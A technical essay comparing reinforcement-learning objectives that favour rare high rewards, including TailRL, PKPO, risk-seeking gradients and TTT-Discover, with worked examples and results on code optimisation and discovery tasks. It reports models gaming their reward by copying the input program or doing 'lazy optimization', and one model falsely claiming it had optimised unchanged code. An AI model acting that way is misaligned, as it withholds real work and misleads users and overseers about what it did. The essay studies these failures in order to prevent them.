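The model is Qwen3-1.7B, trained on slow C++ programs from PIE, a collection of solutions to programming-competition problems. It is given only the slow program and writes a new version. The reward is 0 if the new version fails to compile or fails any test. Otherwise it is the speed-up (the old running time divided by the new one), so copying the slow program earns exactly 1. The times come from a processor simulator, so that timing noise doesn't look like an improvement.

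Before training, the model generated 4096 rewrites of each of 878 test programs. Of these rewrites, 74.4% were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Two versions of the model were then trained, one with GRPO and one with RLOO, using 16 rollouts per program, and both learned to copy the input program. More than 98% of their rewrites passed the tests, the average reward settled just below 1, and entropy fell by a factor of 10 to 100. On one test program, even the best of 64 rollouts from each version matched the input byte for byte, and the GRPO version added a note that it had optimized the code for performance.

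### Why copying wins

Suppose that 16 rewrites of one program include eleven failures, four unchanged copies and one version that runs three times as fast. The mean reward is 7/16, or about 0.44.

| Rollout | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11 | 0 | −0.44 | −4.81 |
| Copy | 4 | 1 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Threefold speed-up | 1 | 3 | 2.56 | 2.56 |

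The four copies have a combined advantage nearly as large as the speed-up's. GRPO and RLOO multiply every advantage in the group by the same number, so this ratio doesn't change. Most groups are also less favorable than this one. If every program had the average speed-up rate of 2.1%, 71% of groups would contain no speed-up, and a copy would be the best answer in those groups.

For a model with these skills, copying maximises the average reward. If correct rewrites that are no faster count as copies, and all other rollouts count as attempts at a real improvement, only 2.7% of the attempts succeed. If each success tripled the speed, an attempt would earn 0.08 on average, while a copy earns 1. At that speedup, attempts would have to succeed more than a third of the time to beat copying, and the learner stops making them long before it can get that good.

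Real attempts can beat copying the input when someone runs several and keeps the fastest. The best of 15 real attempts earns about 1.02 on average, even at the untrained model's success rate, while copying earns 1 no matter how many times it is repeated.

### Every reward level as a pass mark

MaxRL gives rare successes more weight by maximizing the logarithm of the success rate. However, it needs a right-or-wrong reward, and a speed-up has no natural pass mark. With a pass mark of 1.1x, a program that ran ten times as fast would get no more credit than one that barely passed. Raising the mark to 10x would leave almost every group with no passing programs.

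Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL) uses every reward level as a pass mark. Let p(τ) be the probability that a rollout's reward exceeds the level τ, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p(τ) over all levels, which equals the average reward. TailRL maximises the average of its logarithm:

J = ∫ log p(τ) dτ

∇J = ∫ (1/p(τ)) × ∇p(τ) dτ

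A level that 2% of rollouts clear has a weight of 50, while one that half of them clear has a weight of 2.

Because p(τ) is unknown, the learner counts how many rollouts in the group clear each level and divides one unit of credit equally among them. A rollout's weight is its total credit over the levels below its reward. In the group of 16, five rollouts clear the levels between 0 and 1, so each receives 1/5. Only the speed-up clears the levels between 1 and 3, so it receives another 2. The weights are therefore 0 for a failure, 0.2 for a copy and 2.2 for the speed-up. Subtracting the group mean of 0.19 gives −0.19, 0.01 and 2.01. The speed-up now has 40 times the combined weight of the four copies.

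Sorting the rewards from lowest to highest gives the same weights without an integral. With N rollouts, and both the reward and the weight starting from zero,

ω(i) = ω(i − 1) + (r(i) − r(i − 1)) / (N − i + 1)

where r(i) is the ith lowest reward and ω(i) is its weight. The first copy is in 12th place, so it adds 1/5. The other three copies tie with it and add nothing, and the speed-up in 16th place adds 2/1. Only the advantage calculation changes, so the method fits into existing training programs.

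*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) restates the idea as imitation. The learner picks a pass mark at random, picks one of the rollouts that pass, and trains the model to produce that rollout. In the example, it would pick the speed-up 73% of the time and each copy 7%.

TailRL still rewards copying when a group contains nothing better. In a group with twelve failures and four copies, each copy has a centred weight of 0.19. The average effect can be calculated in a simplified model where failing, copying and tripling the speed are three softmax actions with the untrained model's probabilities. In this model, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes copying 2.9 times as hard as tripling the speed. TailRL with groups of 16 pushes the speed-up only slightly harder than copying. With unlimited rollouts, it would push the speed-up more than nine times as hard as copying.

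The result also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward only doubles the weights, but Ramasubramanian and colleagues proved that stretching some parts of the scale more than others is equivalent to giving some pass marks more weight. If the reward is the speed-up, going from 1 to 3 adds two units and going from 3 to 10 adds seven. If the reward is the share of running time saved, the same steps add 0.67 and 0.23, so the larger improvement would matter much less.

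### How the objective relates to best-of-k

The best of k rollouts misses a level only if all k of them miss it. Adding up the chances of clearing each level gives

best-of-k = ∫ [1 − (1 − p(τ))^k] dτ

The logarithm has a matching series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Integrating this series over all levels turns each term into a best-of-k value:

J = (best-of-1 − 1) + (best-of-2 − 1)/2 + (best-of-3 − 1)/3 + …

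∇J = ∇best-of-1 + ½ ∇best-of-2 + ⅓ ∇best-of-3 + …

This is MaxRL's series with best-of-k in place of pass@k, and the two are identical for right-or-wrong rewards. The series doesn't require choosing in advance how many attempts the finished model will get.

As with MaxRL, a group of N rollouts estimates the first N terms, and subtracting the mean weight removes the Nth. The weights in a group always add up to its highest reward (3 in the example), so their mean is 1/N of that reward, which is what the Nth term contributes. With 16 rollouts, TailRL therefore trains the model for up to 15 attempts.

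### The model that kept trying

With TailRL, the model's average reward during training rose to 2.92, nearly three times the reward for copying. TailRL also beat GRPO and RLOO on average reward, the measure they are designed to maximise, because the model kept attempting improvements long enough to become good at them.

On the test programs, the best of 1024 rewrites ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO. The untrained model's best rewrite out of 1024 typically ran nearly twice as fast as the original, so ordinary training with GRPO or RLOO had made the model worse at this task.

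The largest speed-ups need not involve a better algorithm. One test program computes the *edit distance* between two strings, which is the fewest single-letter changes that turn one into the other. TailRL's best of 64 rewrites ran 27 times as fast as the original, and the untrained model's best ran 5 times as fast. Both kept the original algorithm but stopped clearing a table of a million entries before using it. TailRL's version also replaced the input and output functions with simpler ones. Such changes work on many competition programs, which may be why the model could learn a general habit from a few lucky rewrites, but we can't tell from one example how much of the 7.7 comes from them.

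The gain came with lower reliability, since a single rewrite from the TailRL model was less likely to be correct than one from the models that copied the input. This matters to someone who uses the first answer, but a user with a good test suite can discard the failures and keep the original program if nothing passes.

All the runs stopped after 300 steps, one pass through the training programs. TailRL was still improving then, so the results compare the methods after equal training but don't show how far each could improve. Each method had three runs, all with the same small model. A larger model that found more speed-ups at the start might not end up copying the input under GRPO.

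### Mazes, clicks and bounding boxes

The maze experiments tested how rare a success can be before TailRL fails to learn from it. TailRL learned even when shortest paths made up only 0.012% of attempts at the start of training, the lowest rate tested, while GRPO and RLOO were unreliable at that rate. At higher starting rates, up to 0.83%, the methods differed less in single-attempt performance, but TailRL still gained more from extra attempts.

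Each training step used 256 mazes with 16 rollouts each, so a policy that found the shortest path in 0.012% of rollouts produced about one shortest path every two steps. In a separate test from a starting rate of 0.024%, TailRL with only 4 rollouts per maze did barely better than the other methods. Four rollouts find fewer successes and limit the weight of a rare level to 3, compared with 15 for 16 rollouts. TailRL improved sharply with 16 rollouts and only a little more beyond that. RLOO never produced a shortest path, even with 256 rollouts per maze, and GRPO barely improved.

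In another experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to read a screenshot and an instruction and give the coordinates of the right place to click. The reward combined closeness to the target with bonuses for hitting it and for a readable answer. They tested the models on 1581 items from ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software. TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but with more attempts, RLOO soon stopped improving while TailRL kept improving. The smaller TailRL model matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 8 attempts, and the larger one with 4.

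These ratios are large partly because RLOO gained little from extra attempts. Each method had only one training run per model size, so the variation between runs is unknown. Pass@k also assumes that something can identify the correct click. A test suite and a timer can identify the best program, but an assistant using a real screen often can't check several clicks before making one.

The last task tested the theory directly. A network drew a box around an object in a photograph, and the reward was the overlap between its box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The network chose each of four coordinates from 50 values, which gave 6.25 million possible boxes, few enough to calculate p(τ) exactly. Training on the exact objective did about as well as or better than standard supervised training, which shows the network the correct coordinates. Sampled versions came closer to the exact one as the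 number of rollouts grew. TailRL with 16 rollouts beat GRPO and RLOO with 1024. With 1024 rollouts each, TailRL's average overlap exceeded that of the better of the other two methods by about 0.09 on easy images and 0.18 on hard ones, where good boxes were rare.

On this task, training with a single pass mark also produced fewer boxes with very high overlap. MaxRL trained with a pass mark of 0.5 did as well as TailRL at producing boxes with at least that much overlap, but only 2% of its boxes exceeded 0.9, compared with 24% for MaxRL with a pass mark of 0.75 and 39% for TailRL.

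### Fixing the number of attempts in advance

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train a model for one chosen number of attempts, k. Their method, PKPO, assigns credit using every subset of k rollouts in a group. In the version they prefer, a rollout's credit is how much it raises the best reward in each subset that contains it, averaged over all subsets.

In the group of 16 with k = 8, a copy raises a subset's best reward only when the other seven rollouts all fail, which is rare. Each copy therefore gets a credit of 0.03, while the speed-up gets 1.03 and the failures get 0. The speed-up receives ten times as much credit as the four copies combined.

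PKPO and TailRL differ most on levels the model already reaches easily. PKPO weights a level with pass probability p by k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

| Chance of clearing the level | PKPO with k = 8 | TailRL with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 14.9 |
| 2% | 6.9 | 13.1 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | Almost 0 | 1.1 |

If each attempt clears a level 90% of the time, at least one of eight attempts is almost certain to clear it. PKPO therefore gives almost no weight to making that level more reliable, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives every level a weight of 1 and TailRL gives each a weight of at least 1.

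Walder and Karkhanis trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with 16 rollouts per problem. In the table, k = 1 is ordinary training.

| Test | Pass@1, k = 1 | Pass@1, k = 8 | Pass@16, k = 1 | Pass@16, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, easy subset | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |

On the first two tests, pass@1 fell by one or two points while pass@16 rose by more. On the puzzles, ordinary training had stalled after finding a solution to only 12% of the training set. With k = 8, the model found solutions to 84% of it, and both pass@1 and pass@16 rose. When successes are this rare, training for several attempts can improve a single attempt more than ordinary training does.

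k can also change during training. On MATH, a model trained with k = 8 for 1500 steps and then k = 1 scored higher than an ordinarily trained model on pass@k for every k above 1, and no lower on pass@1.

The updates become noisier as k approaches the group size, because there are fewer distinct subsets to average over, and only one when k equals the group size. Decugis and colleagues point out that in that case, with right-or-wrong rewards, a correct answer gets credit only if it is the sole success in its group. An earlier method that works this way reached a pass@16 of just 10% on the puzzles.

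PKPO's preferred version never gives a rollout negative credit. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) argues that PKPO's estimators can overstate advantages, and proposes an estimator whose advantages average zero. This could matter because, in bandit experiments by Chung and colleagues, learners with low baselines tended to commit to whatever they had sampled first.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with PKPO on two of their four tasks. In the mazes, PKPO improved pass@1 from every starting policy, but its pass@1 stayed below TailRL's. On the photographs, with the same number of rollouts, the two had similar best-of-1024 scores, but TailRL's boxes were much better on average. Both results fit the weights in the table. The C++ experiment did not include PKPO, so it is unknown whether PKPO would have avoided copying the input.

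### Changing the reward instead

Researchers who train models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, have seen the same shortcut and mostly responded by changing the reward. In early experiments for *Kevin* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to speed up. The copies were probably the only answers in their groups with a positive reward, and advantage normalisation amplified them. *Kevin* switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, but that model sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the slow ones unchanged. *Kevin* then gave zero reward to any answer that called the reference library's functions.

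Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, call this habit *lazy optimization*. During their training, the share of kernels at least as fast as the reference kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stalled after about 100 steps. Their basic reward for a correct kernel was 1 plus its speed-up, with the speed-up capped at 3 to limit the effect of timing errors. The bonus for correctness favors the safe answers. In the group of 16, the four safe answers would earn 2 each and the faster answer 4, so the safe answers would get a total advantage of 5.0 and the faster answer 3.25.

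Liu and colleagues also compare each rollout only with the others, as RLOO does, so that a rare high reward does not reduce its own advantage. But training with RLOO still led to copying in the C++ experiment. Liu and colleagues address the shortcut more directly by rejecting answers that never run a newly written kernel and by giving extra reward for working on the parts that take the most time. On one set of benchmark tasks, 31.6% of their 14-billion-parameter model's kernels ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, compared with 9.2% for an earlier model trained only for correctness.

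A better reward can also work with larger models and without a new objective. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast programs from scratch, so there was no input to copy. Simply adding running time to a correctness reward had almost no effect. They then built tests that take longer to run, isolated the timing from other work on the same machines, and compared many ways of turning times into rewards. With an adapted version of GRPO, the share of first attempts that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution rose from 18.0% to 31.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.7% to 50.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Overall correctness stayed about the same. In *RLPF* (2026), the share of correct programs that were no faster than the baseline was 36.6% after training for correctness alone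 and 15.0% after training with a performance reward.

The C++ experiment kept the reward fixed and changed only the learning rule. An alternative would be to set the reward to the speed-up minus 1, with zero for slower programs. A copy would then earn no more than a failure, and in the group of 16 only the threefold speed-up would have a positive advantage. GRPO might have avoided copying with that reward, but Ramasubramanian and colleagues did not test it. The designer would also need to know which mediocre answer the model will settle on. That is easy when the answer is a copy of the input, but harder in a task like the mazes, where a policy can earn partial credit in many ways.

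## Searching for one record-breaking solution

Someone looking for the fastest version of a program, or for a better mathematical bound, can discard every attempt except the best. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as a solution that scores higher than the best one known. By that standard, a policy succeeds if it sets a record in one of 512 attempts and fails in the other 511. Its average reward is very low, but that does not matter because nobody will use the policy after the search ends.

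A new record also barely raises the average reward. If the fastest known program takes 2000 microseconds and the reward is the inverse of the running time, a program that takes 1900 microseconds gets only about 5% more reward than one that equals the record, even though saving those 100 microseconds may have required a new idea.

### Learning only from the top of each batch

An early method for this aim comes from the search for formulas that fit a set of data. In *Deep Symbolic Regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019), a neural network writes a formula one symbol at a time and earns a reward that approaches 1 as the formula's error approaches zero. The *risk-seeking policy gradient* maximises the average reward of the top fraction ε of these formulas. For a batch of N formulas, the estimate is

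1/(εN) × Σ (R − R_ε) × ∇ log π, summed over formulas with R ≥ R_ε

where R is a formula's reward and R_ε is the cut-off for the top fraction. This is REINFORCE with the cut-off as the baseline and everything below the cut-off left out. The baseline follows from the objective. The top fraction has a fixed size, so making a good formula more common pushes out one at the cut-off, and the gain is the difference between their rewards.

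In the group of 16 C++ rewrites from the previous section, with eleven failures, four copies and one threefold speed-up, the cut-off for the top quarter is 1, so the speed-up would get an advantage of 2 and the copies would get 0. If the group had contained only failures and copies, the learner would not have changed, whereas the other methods would have reinforced copying.

Petersen and colleagues tested the method on 12 standard formulas, with 100 runs per formula and 2 million attempts per run. They counted a run as a success only if the network found exactly the right formula. One alternative used the ordinary policy gradient, and another kept a list of the best formulas so far and trained the network to imitate them.

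| Formula to recover | Risk-seeking | Imitating the best so far | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 93% | 1% |
| √x | 96% | 21% | 5% |
| sin(x) + sin(x + x²) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 83.6% | 75.2% | 46.7% |

All three versions used the same network and the same restrictions on formulas, so the differences come from the training objective. Imitation achieved more than three-quarters of the gain over the ordinary gradient, so most of that gain came from concentrating on the best formulas, by whatever method. On √x, the ordinary gradient finished with a higher average reward than the risk-seeking version, but its best formulas stopped improving early, while the risk-seeking version kept finding better ones until the end.

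### Training on a single problem

Yuksekgonul and colleagues pursue the same aim with language models in *TTT-Discover*. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve search for discoveries by prompting a model with fixed parameters. TTT-Discover instead keeps training the model on the one problem it is trying to solve, a practice called *test-time training*.

The main experiments use gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each run has 50 steps. At every step, the program picks eight earlier solutions and has the model write 64 new attempts to improve on each, for a total of 512 rollouts. It scores them, stores the best, and makes one update to a small set of added parameters. A full run uses 25,600 rollouts and costs about $500.

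### Exponential weights

The *entropic objective* replaces the average reward with

J = log E[exp(β × R)]

where E is the average over rollouts and β sets the strength of the preference for high rewards. Dividing J by β gives a quantity close to the average reward when β is small and close to the highest possible reward when β is large. The gradient weights each rollout by exp(βR) divided by the average of exp(βR), and subtracting 1 from this weight gives the advantage. (A separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original version.)

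In the bandit with returns of 1, 1.1 and 10, the ordinary gradient pushes the slightly better action twice as hard as the far better one. With β = 1, the expected push is 0.89 for the far better action and −0.26 for the slightly better one.

The next table applies the weighting to the 16 C++ rewrites, whose rewards are 0 for a failure, 1 for a copy and 3 for the speed-up. Like TTT-Discover, it compares each rollout's weight with the average weight of the others.

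| Strength β | Speed-up's share of the weight | Advantage of the speed-up | Advantage of each copy | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.31 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.8 | 0.21 | −0.29 |
| 0.98 | 47% | 12.1 | 0.05 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 91% | 148 | −0.75 | −0.97 |

At β = 0.1, the learner divides credit much as it would under ordinary training. Near β = 1, the copies get almost no credit, as they do under TailRL. At β = 2, the learner makes copies less likely, and the speed-up determines most of the update. The exponential also makes a learner prefer gambles to safe rewards with the same average, which does little harm when the search keeps only its best result.

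### Why the strength has to change

Earlier work had recommended a constant β of 2, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues could not find a constant that worked across tasks. Early in a search, some rollouts are far better than others, and a large β lets one of them dominate the update, which makes training unstable. Later, all the rollouts are good and their rewards differ only slightly. If the rewards in the example differed by a hundredth as much, the speed-up's advantage at β = 2 would fall from 148 to 0.06.

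TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group. It raises β until the KL divergence between the rollouts' shares of the weight and equal shares reaches ln 2, the same divergence as splitting all the weight equally among half of the rollouts. For the C++ group, β is about 0.98. If the reward differences shrank a hundredfold, β would rise to about 98 and every advantage would stay the same.

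The drawback is that the size of an improvement no longer affects the weights. If 63 rollouts in a group of 64 have equal rewards and one is better, that one gets about 31% of the weight whether it is 1% better or ten times better. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect. This matters little in a discovery problem, because late improvements are usually slight and the program stores the best solution anyway.

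### Choosing which solution to extend

A model that starts from scratch every time can build only what fits into one attempt. TTT-Discover therefore keeps an archive of earlier solutions, much as Go-Explore keeps an archive of game states, and asks the model to improve one of them. It picks those with the highest score on

Q + c × (range of rewards in the archive) × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Here Q is the best reward among the solutions that the model produced directly from this one, or this solution's own reward if the model has not yet extended it. P is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T is the total number of extensions so far, n is the number made from this solution and its descendants, and c sets how strongly the program favours solutions with a low n.

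The rule is adapted from PUCT, which the Go-playing program AlphaZero uses to choose moves. AlphaZero's Q is an average because a player must accept whatever follows a move. In a search for a record, a starting point that led to 63 failures and one excellent program is more useful than one that led to 64 mediocre programs, so the adapted rule uses the maximum for Q.

To keep the starting points varied, the eight solutions chosen at each step also cannot be ancestors or descendants of one another, and the archive accepts only the two best results from each extended solution. The archive holds the 1000 solutions with the highest rewards, plus the initial ones.

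### Results against people and plain sampling

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human results, the best earlier AI results and the best of 25,600 independent samples from the same model. TriMul is a matrix operation used to predict protein structures. In the two AtCoder contests, programmers had to design a fishing net and schedule apple production. The last task is to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

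| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 processor, µs (lower) | 1371 | – | 5390 | 1161 |
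| TriMul on an A100 processor, µs (lower) | 4531 | – | 9220 | 2198 |
| AtCoder fishing net (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder apple production (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Cell data, blood sample (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The GPU kernels are the strongest result. On the A100, the model's best program took less than half as long as the best human entry, even though the training reward measured speed only on the H100. The programs found by plain sampling were far slower than the human entries on both GPUs.

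The new method contributed less to several of the other records. In the fishing-net contest, the search began with an earlier AI program that would have placed fifth, and the resulting program beat the best human by 65 points, or about 0.01%. On the cell data, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve scored 0.70 with the same number of samples. TTT-Discover did not set a record on the second autocorrelation inequality, and on another kernel task its programs were not significantly faster than the best human one.

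Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem in 1955. It concerns ways to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size. For each k, we count the pairs in which the number from the first set exceeds the number from the second by k. The problem is to find how small the largest count can be, as a fraction of n, when n is very large. Any valid construction proves an upper bound. *Erdős minimum overlap constant* reports that this bound fell from 0.382002 in 1996 to 0.380927 in 2016 and 0.380924 with AlphaEvolve.

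TTT-Discover lowered AlphaEvolve's upper bound by 0.000048, closing about 2.5% of the gap to the best lower bound, 0.379005. This improvement was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, but less than a twentieth of the one made in 2016. Plain sampling from gpt-oss-120b achieved more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve.

### Objective or reuse?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on the TriMul task with different parts removed, using the same number of rollouts for each version. The times below come from their own H100 tests, so the full method's time differs from its official result.

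| Training objective | Choice of starting solution | Best time, µs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | PUCT | 1203 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | PUCT | 1484 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1986 |
| No training | PUCT | 2061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Usually the best so far, otherwise random | 1329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Always from scratch | 5274 |
| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5329 |
| No training | Always from scratch | 5352 |

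Reuse made the largest difference, cutting the time from 5352 to 2061 microseconds without any training. Training for average reward saved only another 75 microseconds. Replacing the average with the entropic objective saved 783 more, of which 281 came from adapting β. The entropic objective made almost no difference without reuse, when the model could not build on its successes. The archive alone did not produce a program faster than the best human one.

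The table reports one run per version, and a better-tuned constant β might narrow the gap. But the weak result for average reward has some outside support. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) trained a model on its test problems with ordinary GRPO and found that performance peaked after one or two steps and then declined. Those runs used only 320 rollouts, on tasks with frequent rewards.

Even when only the best solution matters, a learner can do better if it is also rewarded for attempts that don't set a record. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compared rewards for test-time training on three tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is the starting program and 1 is the best human result. Rewarding only attempts that beat the best score so far led to an average of 0.29, compared with 1.03 when attempts in the top 30% of scores were rewarded. The second scheme also graded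 weaker attempts differently, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Still, new records are so rare that a learner rewarded only for them has little to learn from.

### Directions that look bad at first

A new approach often scores worse than a refined old one until it has been refined too. Strongly weighting high rewards can make the model abandon a new approach after a few poor attempts. The archive offers limited protection because it also favours high rewards.

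Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, measured this narrowing in small runs with Qwen3-8B and 64 rollouts per step. They sorted correct solutions into families of algorithms and calculated the entropy of the mix. Under TTT-Discover's entropic objective, the entropy had fallen to 0.65 bits by step 5, which is less than two equally common families would give. They then trained five sets of added parameters in parallel and gave a bonus to rollouts on which the five disagreed most. This kept the entropy at about 1.42 bits and raised the best reward on three of four tasks. Riaz and colleagues attribute the narrowing to maximising average reward, but the version that narrowed was already using the entropic objective instead.

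*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for surprise. A small network learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each token. When the language model writes a token other than its most probable one, CURIO adjusts that token's advantage, raising it if the prediction error was larger than average and lowering it if smaller. The weight of this adjustment falls during training.

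Feng and colleagues compared CURIO with a version that lacks the bonus and is essentially TTT-Discover. The table shows averages over three runs with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Problem | Without the bonus | CURIO |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380918 | 0.380880 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50376 | 1.50315 |
| Hadamard, a matrix-design task (higher) | 0.785 | 0.928 |
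| Cell data, blood sample (higher) | 0.701 | 0.716 |

CURIO also did better on these problems with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the two methods tied on packing circles into a square. The comparison somewhat favours CURIO, because Feng and colleagues chose the bonus strength for most tasks by testing on those same tasks. The strongest bonus they tried did worse than no bonus on some tasks. They do not report how much results varied between runs.

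The results do not show that CURIO works by rescuing neglected approaches. Its programs were more varied, but the measure of variety compares their length, number of lines and characters, so two programs that use the same idea can count as different. A direct test would follow approaches that scored poorly at first and count how many later produced the best solution.

A good idea can also score badly because the model wrote faulty code for it. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposes a change in words, and a much larger model with fixed parameters writes the program. Only the small model is trained, using the same entropic objective. On a shape-packing task, training an 8-billion-parameter small model cost about 58% less than training the 120-billion-parameter model that wrote the code, and the scores were similar (83.2 and 83.7). An idea still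 gets a low reward if its program is faulty, but this happens less often when a stronger model writes the code.

*HarnessTTT* (2026) also trains a separate model instead of the one that writes solutions. This model learns to improve the *harness*, the instructions and software that organise the search. On two tasks, this gave better final results than a scaled-down version of TTT-Discover's approach.

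### Do the records still stand?

Other systems have beaten most of these results. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that the Erdős bound had fallen twice more by June 2026. Agents on their EinsteinArena platform, where participants can see and extend one another's solutions, lowered it to 0.380871, and a system called SimpleTES then lowered it to 0.380868. The EinsteinArena agents also lowered the first autocorrelation bound from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609.

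In the apple-production contest, SimpleTES scored 849,325,750, and Jiang and colleagues then scored 850,082,731. On the cell data, CURIO averaged 0.716 and 0.741 on the two test sets, slightly above TTT-Discover's original 0.71 and 0.73. TTT-Discover's score in the fishing-net contest may still be the highest.

Kernel times are harder to compare because they depend on the machine and its software. TTT-Discover's official time on the H100 was 1161 microseconds. *Aster* (2026) reports 1114 and *K-Search* (2026) reports 1030, each from its own tests. In a single environment, Jiang and colleagues measured 1131 microseconds for K-Search's program, 1262 for TTT-Discover's and 1129 for their own. K-Search's program was still faster than TTT-Discover's, but it took 10% longer than first reported, so *Aster*'s 4% lead over TTT-Discover could come from the set-up. On the A100, *EurekAgent* (2026) reports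 that its program was about 10.8% faster than TTT-Discover's when both were timed on the same machine.

SimpleTES, which overtook TTT-Discover on two problems, mainly searches with a model whose parameters stay fixed, so setting a record does not require training. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods more fairly, using the same models and the same nominal number of rollouts for both. With the 8-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover did slightly better on all six mathematical problems, while SimpleTES did better on the cell data. With the 14-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover was ahead on the cell data and on every mathematical problem except Hadamard.

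## Rare successes that should not be learned: luck and faulty graders

The methods that amplify rare successes assume a high return is worth repeating. Suppose a learner can pay 1 for a bet that pays 60 with a probability of 1%. It gains 59 when it wins and loses 1 otherwise, so the average return is −0.40, compared with 0 for not betting. A second bet costs the same and pays 200 with the same probability. Its average return is 1, so the learner should take it.

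The table shows how four rules value each bet. Not betting is worth 0 under every rule.

| Rule | Bet that pays 60 | Bet that pays 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| Self-imitation, average positive weight with a value estimate of 0 | 0.59 | 1.99 |
| Exponential objective with a strength of 0.1 | 1.51 | 15.3 |
| Truncated mean with a threshold of 50 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

Self-imitation gives zero weight to the 99 losses in every hundred bets, while the one win gives a weight of 0.59 when averaged over all hundred. Ordinary updates on fresh play push against betting by 0.40 on average, which is too little to cancel the replayed wins if both kinds of update count equally. Prioritised replay would favour betting even more, because wins are the only stored steps with nonzero priority. Under the exponential objective, the losing bet scores higher than not betting at any strength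 above about 0.016.

The truncated mean, one of the robust estimators, rejects the losing bet only because it discards every win, so it also rejects the good bet. The average return ranks both bets correctly but takes many bets to estimate. A single win in the first few tries reveals the size of the prize but gives the learner almost no information about the odds. The losing bet's return has a standard deviation of about 6, so the learner needs about 900 bets before the standard error of its average falls to 0.2, which is half the difference in expected return between betting and not betting.

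### Chance in the learner and chance in the world

Oh and colleagues justify self-imitation with a lower bound that holds for average returns in any environment. A single stored return can safely replace the average only if the environment is deterministic. For the losing bet, the average return gives a correct bound of −0.40, but a stored win gives a false bound of 59.

In the first three-armed bandit, one action always returned 10, and that return was rare only because the policy seldom chose the action. The learner could repeat the success by making the action more likely. With the bet, the policy controls only whether to bet, and the chance of winning each time stays at 1% however often it bets.

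*Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018) already warned that randomness in the environment can make it hard to find the best policy by imitating the best past rollouts. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) nevertheless overestimates returns on purpose, on the grounds that optimism can encourage exploration when rewards are sparse. Overestimates do less harm if later experience can correct them, but a rule that ignores every low return never corrects them.

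A simulator that can repeat the same random events lets researchers measure how much of the randomness in reward comes from the environment. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to handle requests in a simulated back office where tools sometimes failed. On each of 16 tasks, Sakib fixed eight schedules of tool failures and ran the model eight times under each. Differences between the schedules accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% after it.

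Skill does not explain all the variance left after accounting for the schedule. In the losing bet example, winning is entirely luck, but if the learner bets half the time, a winning schedule changes the return only in the runs where it bets. The schedule therefore accounts for only about half of the variance.

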